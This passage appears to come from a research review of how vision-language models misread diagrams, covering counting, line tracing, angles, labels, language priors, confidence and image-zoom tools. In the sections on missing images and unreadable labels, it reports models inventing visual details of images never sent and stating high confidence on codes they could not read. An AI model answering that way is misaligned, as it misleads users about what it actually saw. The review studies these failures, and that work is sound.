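*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested counting on 200 drawings of separate shapes, such as triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly counted the shapes of one class in 72.0% of the drawings. When asked for the total number of shapes, it was right in 96.5%, including all 130 drawings with up to 20 shapes. It also judged 95.9% of single, cropped-out shapes correctly.

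Chen and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that most of the counting errors come from something other than missing or misreading individual shapes. The average drawing has 19 shapes, and the model has to classify every one. At 95.9% accuracy per shape, with independent errors, it would classify all 19 correctly in only 45% of drawings, well below the 72% it achieved. Even if it made mistakes only on shapes of the requested class, of which there are about three per drawing, misclassification would make roughly one count in eight wrong.

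There is better evidence that models lose track of what they have counted. When Chen and colleagues printed a number above each shape and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by about 17 for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL-30B. On the plain drawings, GPT-5.4 mini mostly identified shapes by vague positions such as "on the left side", and in one example it counted the same ellipse twice. Shading the shapes raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points, and adding grid lines lowered it by 4.1, so extra marks don't generally help. But for Claude, numbering recovered only 6 of the 28 points it had lost.

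A wrong count can also come from faulty reasoning about a diagram the model has read correctly. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu used drawings of numbered circles joined by lines and asked questions such as how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one without visiting a circle twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash, set to a low level of reasoning, got 144 of 392 questions wrong, and in 115 of those cases it had transcribed the drawing perfectly. The size of the answer mattered most. A larger set of questions, some of which gave the model an exact list of the lines instead of the picture, included 292 with a correct answer of at least a million. The model got 2 of those right. On an easier task, counting the separate black regions in small pixel images, it was right all 40 times.

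With larger drawings, of 49 to 100 circles, reading the picture became the main problem. Programs that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from an exact list of the lines solved 57 of 60 questions, while programs it wrote from the picture solved 6. In a separate transcription test on 24 of these drawings, the model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. It missed less than 2% of all lines, yet transcribed only 13 of the 24 drawings exactly. When Liu turned drawings by 90 degrees, the model again missed mostly the lines that were now horizontal. The 2024 models also counted columns better than rows (71% against 61%), which are separated by horizontal lines. It is unclear why the models had more trouble with horizontal lines.

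### Following a line to its end

To read a circuit diagram, a model has to follow one wire while others run beside it. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, using drawings of wires that never cross or overlap. Each wire had colored dots along it, and the model had to list the dots in order from one end to the other. Gemini 3 Flash listed the dots correctly for 76.7% of the wires, GPT-5.4 for 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12.5%.

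Between 40% and 54% of each model's errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire and continued along a neighbouring one. On the whiteboard, a model that jumped could start on the branch through R2 and report that it leads to R3.

To find out whether the neighbouring lines caused the jumps, Hong and colleagues drew a single spiral with eight dots and wound it more and more tightly, keeping its length and thickness the same. From the loosest spirals to the tightest, GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%, and Kimi K3's from 91.3% to 8.7%, while people's scores fell from 100% to 98.6%.

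Reasoning before answering helped most models only a little, but it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points. GPT-5.4 used about seven times as many reasoning tokens on those spirals as on the loosest ones. In much of its reasoning on tight spirals, it worked out how the rings were arranged instead of following the line. That approach may not help with a wire that has no regular shape. Telling the models to trace step by step made little difference, even though they could describe the right procedure.

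Crossings also make lines harder for models to follow. In *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026), models had to follow a line that could cross itself and list the labelled points along it. Other lines nearby affected the models less than other features of the drawing did, but their effect compounded. In a related test, models showed a consistent bias toward reading from left to right, which could cause errors when a wire doubles back.

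### Touching, lengths and angles

A wire that stops just short of a resistor doesn't connect to it, so reading a circuit can depend on seeing whether two marks touch. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether two filled circles touched, even when the gap between them was as wide as a circle's radius. Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors on Liu's pixel images, which also depend on which squares touch, but whole squares are much easier to distinguish than a hairline gap is to detect.

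*VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 models on questions about lengths, angles and other visible properties of geometric figures, charts and chemical structures. The questions need almost no reasoning. The table shows results on figures from existing datasets.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether lines in a chart intersect | 50% | 58% | 72% | 95% |
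| Length | 20% | 34% | 59% | 93% |
| Angle | 20% | 38% | 56% | 87% |
| Value in a chart | 20% | 46% | 86% | 93% |

Kamoi and colleagues report an overall score of 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its scores on the individual tasks average 69.6% when weighted by the number of questions. The same calculation reproduces the reported averages for GPT-4o and people, so 79.0% is probably a mistake.

Clutter alone doesn't explain the low scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, did poorly even on figures made of two or three lines.

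The models in Chen and colleagues' test could tell clearly different sizes apart but sometimes confused similar ones. Each shape had a scale factor between 0.10 and 0.95. When two shapes' factors differed by at least 0.20, every model ordered them correctly at least 97.5% of the time. When the factors differed by less than 0.10, the models did so only 67.5% to 82.2% of the time. Many geometry figures aren't drawn to scale, so a model should rely on the written lengths there. Misjudging a length matters more in a bar chart or a floor plan.

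Angles were harder. No model ranked all the angles in a drawing correctly more than 16% of the time, though Claude Opus 4.7 put 88.5% of pairs in the right order. Some errors came from measuring the wrong side of the angle rather than from measuring inaccurately. Claude read a 351-degree angle as about 10 degrees, but corrected this to about 350 when the researchers shaded the area between the two rays. Shading reduced the rate of this mistake from 3.3% to 1.7% for Claude and from 18.4% to 8.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

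### Dials and axes

To read a dial, a model has to relate the direction of a hand to a scale. Chen and colleagues drew clocks with tick marks but no numerals and asked models to rank them by time. They counted a reading as correct if it was within five minutes of the actual time. Claude Opus 4.7 read 10.6% of clocks correctly and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 58.2%. GPT-5.4 mini gave no time for 34% of the clocks and read 90.3% of the rest correctly. Claude ordered angles better than the other four models, so judging directions well is evidently not enough to read a clock.

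Part of the difficulty was finding the right place on the scale. On dials without numerals, the five models' average accuracy at ranking the clocks was 23.9%. Adding two numerals raised it only to 25.3%, but four raised it to 31.8% and a full set of twelve to 38.0%. With all twelve printed, Claude read 28.6% of clocks correctly and Gemini 82.5%. A hand-drawn voltmeter may cause similar trouble, because its scale often has only a few numbers.

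The chart values in Kamoi and colleagues' test were easier for the better models. Claude Opus 4 got 80% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%.

### Left and right

A diode's direction or a battery's polarity can depend on which end is on the left. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, showed models computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table, in 4,032 combinations, and asked about the objects' positions using eight wordings. They also gave the models a written description in place of the picture. The accompanying table shows six of the eight wordings, with results for Meta's Llama 3.2 (11B).

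| What the model had to do | From the picture | From the description |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether A is to the left or right of B | 98% | 98% |
| Judge a statement about A and B true or false | 86% | 99% |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86% | 93% |
| Choose a wrong statement from four | 44% | 85% |
| Name the object on one side of the table | 88% | 98% |
| Name both objects in "The … is to the left (or right) of the …" | 26% | 96% |

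Llama completed the sentence correctly from the description, so it understood the last wording. It could also usually name the object on one side of the table, but it failed when it had to get both names from the picture and put them in the right order. A model's score on one wording can therefore be a poor guide to its score on another. All three models in this test were small and open, and all did worse than chance at using the picture to choose a wrong statement.

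At least one larger and newer model still has difficulty with spatial relations. According to *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 42.9% of questions about spatial relations, compared with 88.6% for people. The benchmark covers spatial understanding in general, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 confuses left and right in a clean diagram.

### Labels and parts

A model can read every label in a diagram correctly and still attach one to the wrong part. Kamoi and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a figure contains a triangle ABC. To answer, a model has to find the three letters and check that lines join the points they mark. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66%. Guessing would give 50%, and people score 97%.

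The circled-letter task suggests that models locate labels imprecisely. The 2024 models could spell out the whole word, but when they named the wrong letter, it was often one next to the circled letter. Putting three spaces between letters raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 95%.

Other tests found similar problems. *MATHGLANCE* (2025) has about 1,600 questions that test whether models can classify shapes, count, identify relationships and locate objects in mathematical diagrams. Models did worst at locating objects precisely. *GeoBench* (2025) describes models misreading labelled segments in complex figures and failing to notice that points lay on one line, but it gives only examples. In *TriGeoBench* (2026), models that redrew geometry figures as code still struggled with annotations and fine relations between parts. Tran and colleagues likewise found that the most common label error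 in redrawn figures was a correct label on the wrong object.

### Weighing the explanations

Lost resolution is a poor explanation for most of these errors. In the 2024 test, enlarging the images made little difference on most tasks, though it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet count overlapping shapes. Hong and colleagues doubled the resolution of their spirals without much improvement, and even at the original resolution no patch contained more than one dot. GPT-5.4's large gain from reasoning is further evidence, since reasoning adds no detail to the picture. Liu's horizontal and vertical lines had the same thickness, so resolution alone doesn't explain why the model missed more of the horizontal ones. Resolution clearly matters for very small text, but the shapes in these tests were mostly large.

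The 2024 paper gives good evidence against a second possible explanation for errors on touching circles and crossing lines, that the vision encoder fails to record what the question requires. In two small models, a simple readout of the encoder's vectors counted crossings with over 99% accuracy. The models themselves answered 33% and 38% correctly, close to guessing, so they evidently failed to use information their encoders had recorded.

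The evidence is less clear for line following. Hong and colleagues trained a readout to predict the color of the next dot on a wire from the current dot's vector. The table compares the readout's accuracy at the encoder's best layer with the accuracy of the whole model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Drawing | Readout | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One wire alone | 57.0% | 100% |
| One other wire nearby | 48.4% | 98% |
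| Two other wires nearby | 36.6% | 28% |

Hong and colleagues argue that the encoder already weakens information about the wire's path. Their readout got worse as they added wires, and larger encoders did little better. But with a single wire, the readout reached only 57.0% while the model followed the wire perfectly, so the model must have used other vectors or worked out the path in the backbone. The failure with two extra wires could therefore also have arisen in the backbone. Objects other than lines had little effect, so general clutter is not the cause.

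Kamoi and colleagues' results suggest that the language model backbone also contributes to the errors. InternVL2-4B and InternVL2-8B have encoders of the same design and size but different language models. After training on the same kinds of question, the smaller model scored 57.7% on computer-generated figures and the larger one 64.6%. Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B, which also share an encoder design, scored 54.6% and 65.0%. The questions require little reasoning, so the larger language models were probably better at using the visual vectors.

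Scarce training data explains some error types better than others. Kamoi and colleagues trained models on 10,000 examples of each task. Every model became nearly perfect at comparing the sizes of 3D objects, and the larger models improved a lot on lengths and areas. Even on new figures of the same kind, training hardly helped with angles between 3D objects and helped relatively little with finding labelled triangles.

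Training can also teach models a simple form of line tracing. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 96.9% for a model trained to judge whether one of two or three lines joins two boxes. Almost all the test images were redrawn versions of training images, but the model still scored 95.4% after the researchers separated the two sets properly. These results don't show that training would also work for tight spirals or crowded circuits.

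*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) found that large collections of captioned images contain little reliable information about spatial relations such as left and right. But giving more weight to captions with prepositions, or training on the paper's own examples, didn't solve the problem in the models of that time. More data is probably necessary for some of these tasks, but it isn't always enough.

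### Puzzles and real diagrams

Following a tightly wound spiral has little practical use, and a low puzzle score doesn't mean that a model will do badly on every kind of diagram. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 78% on the 2024 puzzles but scored 94.7% on the school science diagrams of AI2D and 90.8% on questions about charts. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but lost to it on the puzzles. Some benchmark questions, though, can be answered without looking closely at the picture.

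Some of these errors recur in more realistic pictures. Liu used software to draw networks as circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and objects on a desk. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed horizontal lines 4.7 times as often as vertical ones and transcribed only 13 of the 48 large diagrams exactly. Hong and colleagues saw models jump between neighbouring lines on metro maps and in pictures of tangled cables. On the maps, some models ruled out station names instead of following the line.

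Chen and colleagues tested numbering on street maps with a GPT-5.5 agent that could mark a copy of the map. On the 41 tasks where it added numbers, it scored 70.1%, compared with 63.7% without this option. The difference is fewer than three tasks, so it is weak evidence that losing track also causes errors on real maps.

*ChitraMiti* (2026) tested five models on Bengali geometry problems, including 500 from textbooks. All five failed on 65.0% of the textbook problems. The paper attributes the failures mainly to combining several geometric relations, rather than to isolated misreadings. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.4% of questions with pictures from the Kangaroo school contest and 75.9% of those without. The two groups contain different questions, and those with pictures may be harder,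 so the gap doesn't measure how much reading pictures lowers accuracy.

None of these studies tests whether the models that do worst on the puzzles also make the most errors on real diagrams. For circuits, the spacing of the wires probably matters a lot. GPT-5.6-sol solved 84.8% of the textbook problems in *CircuitReason-1k*, which it couldn't have done if it regularly switched from one wire to another while tracing a circuit. Textbook circuits usually leave plenty of room between wires. The results for closely spaced lines are more relevant to whiteboard drawings, where the wires may be crowded together.

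## When the model answers from the text or from expectation

A model can misread a clear, well-spaced diagram because it expects something else to be there. Suppose someone labels the sides of a right triangle 3, 4 and 6 and asks a model for the number on the longest side. In ordinary text, a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a third side of 5, so the model may answer 5 instead of 6. This expectation is a language prior, which is what the model predicts from text and training without using the image.

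The model predicts likely text, and the picture is only one of the things that make an answer likely. Bayes' rule shows how a prior and visual evidence combine:

p(5 | image, text) / p(6 | image, text) = [p(5 | text) / p(6 | text)] × [p(image | 5, text) / p(image | 6, text)]

If the text alone makes 5 about 100 times as likely as 6, and the marks in the picture are 20 times as likely to come from a written 6 as from a written 5, the odds are 100/20, or 5 to 1 in favor of 5. In a sharper picture, the marks might favor 6 by 1,000 to 1, which would make the odds 10 to 1 in favor of 6. A model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training on next-token prediction pushes it toward similar behavior. The ideal answer would report the 6 and add that no right triangle has sides 3, 4 and 6, since 9 + 16 is 25, not 36.

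Prior expectations often help a model read unclear text. *Hawkeye* (2026), which trains a model to read illegible text, gives the example of food packaging, where "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts". On a whiteboard, expectations can help a model read a smudged unit correctly, but they can also lead it to misread a resistor value of 4.1 kΩ as 4.7 kΩ, which is a standard size.

### Familiar pictures with one change

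Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered one detail in pictures of familiar things and asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on the altered pictures.

| Picture | Change | Correct |
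|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess and xiangqi starting positions | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the usual answer | 50.9% (guessing: 50%) |

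The mean of the seven averages is 17.1%, and 75.7% of all answers matched the familiar version. GPT-5 later scored about 31%, mostly because it counted the chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time.

A model can know that a Sudoku has nine rows without counting them, so the perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't prove that the models can count. The models of 2024 already miscounted rows in plain grids, so some of the errors on altered pictures may be ordinary counting errors, with the familiar number as a fallback. Removing the background gave better evidence that the models answer from expectation. With less of the picture to suggest the familiar subject, accuracy rose to 38.1%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.1%.

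Vo and colleagues also trained a simple readout to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the vectors inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. The readout was right 95.3% of the time on the encoder's output and 89.1% at the backbone's last layer. The model itself was right 49.7% of the time, and answered "4" for nearly all the five-legged animals. But it was also right only 65.5% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, so the expectation that animals have four legs explains only part of its errors.

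Asking the models to be careful made little difference. Telling the five models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised their accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. On the animal pictures, GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 60.8% when the prompt included labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual, but o4-mini improved only from 0.2% to 8.3%. If a whiteboard shows a textbook circuit with a deliberate change, mentioning the change in the prompt probably helps.

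The grids matter for diagrams too, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns and the models couldn't have memorized them. More than half of the wrong answers continued the pattern of the neighboring cells. In a drawing of ten identical resistors and one different one, the repetition could mislead a model in the same way.

### University problems with and without their figures

A typed question can also supply all or most of an answer before the model uses the picture. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MathSight*, tried to measure this with 661 university mathematics problems from documents that had never been public. About 82% of the problems were in calculus. Five graduate students redrew every figure by hand and photographed the drawings. The researchers also printed the original figures and photographed the prints. They cropped and shrank both sets of photos to match the originals,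 and always gave the model the question as typed text.

| Model | Original figure | Hand-drawn | Photographed print |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 35.6% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

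Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the three versions, but their question-by-question results suggest that GPT-5 did better with the original figures than with either of the other versions. With each of those versions, it missed 51 to 55 questions that it had answered correctly with the originals, and correctly answered only 25 to 27 that it had missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

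Other patterns in the scores are odd. Twelve of the fourteen models did better with photographed prints than with the originals, although a photo of a print can't show more than the original figure. Presumably something else differed between the runs. The scores are also close together for such different models, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL only about three points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 failed all three versions of 48% of the problems, and Qwen3-VL failed all three versions of 51%. Some of these problems may be too hard, but some may have wrong reference answers or lack information needed to solve them.

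The most striking result comes from leaving the figure out. The table compares two multimodal models with text-only models from the same families.

| Input | Qwen3, 235B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model, with the figure | 40.9% | 33.7% |
| Multimodal model, without the figure | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Text model, with a written caption | 28.7% | 25.4% |
| Text model, question only | 24.1% | 24.7% |

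The 50.5% is therefore the score of Qwen3-VL, not of the text model Qwen3-235B, which scored about 24%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on text and that images can act as noise, but an error in how the researchers ran or graded the no-figure tests seems more likely than a real advantage from having no figure. If the scores were correct, a 3-billion-parameter model without figures would beat GPT-5 with figures by 16 points. And if the typed questions were enough, the large text model should also have done well, yet it scored no better than a model with about an eightieth of its parameters.

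Even if the scores were sound, a small effect of photographing wouldn't show that models read photographed figures well. Let T be the percentage of problems a model solves from the text alone, and F the percentage it solves only with the figure's help. If photographing spoils a share q of the figures it needs, then

accuracy = T + F(1 − q)

With T = 32 and F = 8, the model scores 40% on the originals. If photographing makes half of the needed figures unreadable, the score drops only four points, to 36%. Measuring robustness therefore requires questions that the model can't answer without the figure. MATHREAL comes closer to this, because its photographs contain the question as well. A user who sends a whiteboard photo with the words "solve this" also gives the model almost no text to answer from, so the greater risk there is that the model answers from its expectations about familiar circuits.

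### Answers about pictures nobody sent

In a more extreme test, researchers ask about an image without attaching it. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, including science, medicine and text in images. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models described visual details such as license plate numbers and expiry dates without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions like those common in benchmark tests, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time. So if a photo of a circuit on a whiteboard fails to upload, a model may make up a circuit and solve that instead.

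Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, partly through lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple-choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about figures, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without. The paper describes these questions as having four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. The other 23 points or so of the score without images came from clues in the text or memory of the questions, and the images added about 28 more.

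GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it answered as if it had the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. Perhaps it also reasons less carefully when told to guess.

The B-Clean method deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. The method removes too many questions, because if three models each guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of them. It also leaves behind questions on which the models tend to prefer a wrong option. On a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions when given the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

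The same problem appears in other models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with the images removed. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly, though some of these answers were again lucky guesses.

When the image is present, it is harder to tell whether a model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone is not enough to tell, and compares responses with and without the image. A user can do the same by asking the question again without the photo. If the model gives the same specific answer, the photo may have contributed little.

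### Training models to use the picture

Removing typed text during training is one way to keep a model from relying on it. Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOCR*, drew each question onto a white strip below the picture and typed only a general instruction to answer it. In this format Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost an average of 6.9 points across four benchmarks, and up to 12.7 points on one, although it is good at reading text in images. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to a tendency to neglect text in images. An unfamiliar format and occasional misreadings of the question would also lower the scores, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

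They then trained the model on 8,500 problems in this format, in random fonts, colors and sizes. For each problem, the model wrote several answers, and training favored those that scored above their average. The table compares the results with those from the same training on ordinary typed questions. All the test questions were typed.

| Benchmark | Before training | Typed questions | Questions drawn in the image |
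|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 23.4 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| MathVista | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| MathVerse | 43.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| ChartQA | 79.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| Geometry3K | 37.6 | 44.3 | 43.4 |

The gains over ordinary training are modest. The 2.7% improvement given in the paper's summary, for four benchmarks outside the training data, is relative and amounts to 1.4 percentage points. The slight loss on Geometry3K suggests that practice in reading words doesn't carry over to reading the structure of a figure.

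Neglect of the image may begin much earlier, when developers train a language model first and add vision afterwards. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), an August study from Meta and the University of Oxford, varied when images were added during training. With the total fixed at one trillion tokens, models did worse on most visual tasks the later images were added. However, adding images later also meant training on fewer of them. A model that began with 800 billion tokens of pure text had only 200 billion left for mixed training, compared with the full trillion for a model that mixed from the start.

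Another experiment in the study avoids this problem. Five models were trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then all on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models with a longer text phase had smaller outputs from the feed-forward layers reserved for visual tokens, both during training and in use. They also had smaller vectors for the markers around an image and gave less attention to visual tokens. The paper calls this "vision laziness".

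These four measurements agree, but they capture the size of internal signals, not whether answers are right. As the attention-blocking experiments showed, a model can give a token little weight and still depend on it. The study also found that training on text and images together beat six ways of training on them in separate stages, even when the later stages repeated some earlier data. Its main experiments used models of about 2 billion parameters and images of 224 × 224 pixels, which are too small for fine labels. The case for mixing text and images early is reasonable, but these results don't show that a model trained this way would read the 6 on a triangle where it expects a 5.

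Long reasoning may lead a model back to answering from expectation. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that models attended less to the image when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Over 70% of the errors came right after turning points, such as "however", where the model was very unsure of the next word. They propose rewarding attention to the image at these points during training. Some decline is expected, though, because a longer text leaves a smaller share of the total attention for the image. The errors may also cluster at turning points simply because those are the hard parts of a solution.

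### Whether a model admits that it can't read a label

A model that can't read a label should say so instead of filling in a likely value. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested this in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, using random five-character codes printed at different sizes. When the text was less than half the size a model needed, no model read any code correctly, but the models rarely claimed to have read one. Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence on 98% of these images, in every case that the code was unreadable. A confidence figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which statement it refers to.

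The models were less likely to indicate when they couldn't make out small details in real photos. Vohra and Xu used 601 multiple-choice questions and added an option saying there wasn't enough detail to tell. The table covers the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged pieces of it, which suggests that the whole photo had lost the detail. An answer counts as confident if the model gave it a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

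| Model | Said it couldn't tell | Wrong, not confident | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the contrast with the codes, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess and a random code doesn't. A resistor value is in between, since it isn't on a list of options but some values are much more plausible than others. All the models ran with little reasoning, and the prompt explicitly allowed them not to answer. Someone who types only "solve this" doesn't give that permission and might get fewer admissions.

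A model's stated confidence is least useful when the picture is clear but the model's prior expectation is wrong. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate their confidence in their answers about altered pictures. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but they were right 18% of the time.

Developers can train models to abstain, but the examples have to cover the right situations. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) sorts 926 unanswerable questions by what is missing, and a question can belong to several groups. In 485 the relevant detail is too small or too coarse, in 410 something hides it, and only 103 involve unreadable text.

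Researchers can also estimate uncertainty from the probabilities a model gives to its own words. A simple measure averages −log p over the tokens of the answer, where p is the probability of each token. In "The current through R3 is 0.5 A", most of the words are nearly certain whatever the board shows, and they dilute any doubt about the number. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, therefore give more weight to tokens that depend on the picture. In one version, they run the model with and without the image and measure how far the predicted probabilities for token t move apart, which gives dₜ. The answer's uncertainty is then

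U = Σ wₜ · (−log pₜ), where wₜ = dₜ / (d₁ + d₂ + …)

Suppose an answer has eight tokens. One is a number with a probability of 0.30, so its uncertainty is 1.2, and each of the other seven has an uncertainty of 0.05. The plain average is 0.19, which hides the doubt about the number. If the number gets 80% of the weight, the weighted average U is 0.97. A second version weights each token by its attention to the visual tokens. Hoche and colleagues report that weighting by visual signals often improved on existing measures across several kinds of model. They also found that correct and confident answers depended more on the image than wrong or uncertain ones did.

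The method needs token probabilities, and its first version also needs a second run without the image. Its weights can only emphasize uncertainty already present in the model's token probabilities. If a model answers 5 for the triangle labelled 3, 4 and 6 and gives that token a probability of 0.99, the token's uncertainty is 0.01, and no weighting can raise it.

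## Whether zooming, measuring and repeating make readings reliable

A model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a misread label, so its confidence doesn't reveal every error. Examining the photo again sometimes reveals errors that confidence misses, and many current models can do this with image tools. The model writes code that crops the photo, enlarges or rotates part of it, raises the contrast or draws a guide line. A program runs the code and adds the result to the model's input, as visual tokens for a new picture or as text for a measurement. The model then writes more code or gives its answer.

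Measuring positions in pixels lets a model calculate a value instead of estimating it by eye. Suppose a hand-drawn chart has marks for 4 V and 6 V at heights of 120 and 180 pixels, and a bar ends at 135. The bar's value is 4 + 2 × 15/60 = 4.5 V. The calculation is exact, but the result is still wrong if the model mistook a smudge for the end of the bar.

The method became widely known in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 and the smaller o4-mini could crop, zoom and rotate a user's images while reasoning, without help from a separate model. OpenAI reported a score of 95.7% on V* Bench, the test of tiny details in photographs. It also reported that the models sometimes took redundant steps, misread pictures even after making the right crop, and reached different answers when they tried the same problem again.

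*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between models that choose from a fixed set of tools and models that write their own code. Writing code is more flexible. In a geometry problem, for example, a model could draw an extra line on the figure and then reason from the new picture.

### What an enlarged crop can restore

A system limited to 1,500 visual tokens shrinks the photo, which reduces the 6 beside R2 from 40 pixels high to 14. A crop of 800 × 600 pixels around R2 and R3, cut from the original file, needs only 475 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, so it fits at full size and the 6 stays 40 pixels high. This works only if the tool can open the original. If an app has already shrunk the photo, the 6 in the crop is still only 14 pixels high.

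No tool can recover what the camera didn't record. Raising the contrast can make ink in a shadow legible, but not ink that glare has washed out completely.

Enlarging pixels that the model already has can also help. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied 2,753 wrong answers that three open models corrected when also given an enlarged crop of the right region. They then tried less demanding changes, such as enlarging that region using only the pixels from the shrunken picture. When that picture had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, this corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and test. Enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1% to 3%. Enlarging the right region adds no new information, but it represents the region with more visual tokens.

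The table shows the share of these errors that only pixels from the original could correct, averaged over the models.

| Questions about | 17 times fewer pixels | 4 times fewer pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects (V* Bench) | 23% | 12% |
| Small details (ZoomBench) | 41% | 23% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 50% | 23% |

The shares would be lower if the magnification were better chosen. Enlarging small objects made them easier to identify up to about 6 to 12 times their shrunken size per side. Text became no easier to read beyond about 4 times, and very large enlargements made it harder to read. A whiteboard photo reduced to 1,500 tokens has about one-eighth as many pixels as the original, so it falls between the two columns. The original file matters more for the photo's labels than for its resistor symbols, because the labels are text.

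Ge and colleagues gave the models the correct region, which is a big advantage. When the models had to find the region themselves in the most heavily shrunken pictures, the boxes they drew covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. Zooming also turned some right answers into wrong ones. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may locate details better. A user who knows which label matters can avoid the problem of locating it by sending a crop of it.

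Enlarging the image is less promising for tracing connections. Doubling the resolution of tightly wound spirals hardly helped the models that Hong and colleagues tested, and cropping a diagram cuts off wires at the edges of the crop.

### How much tools help

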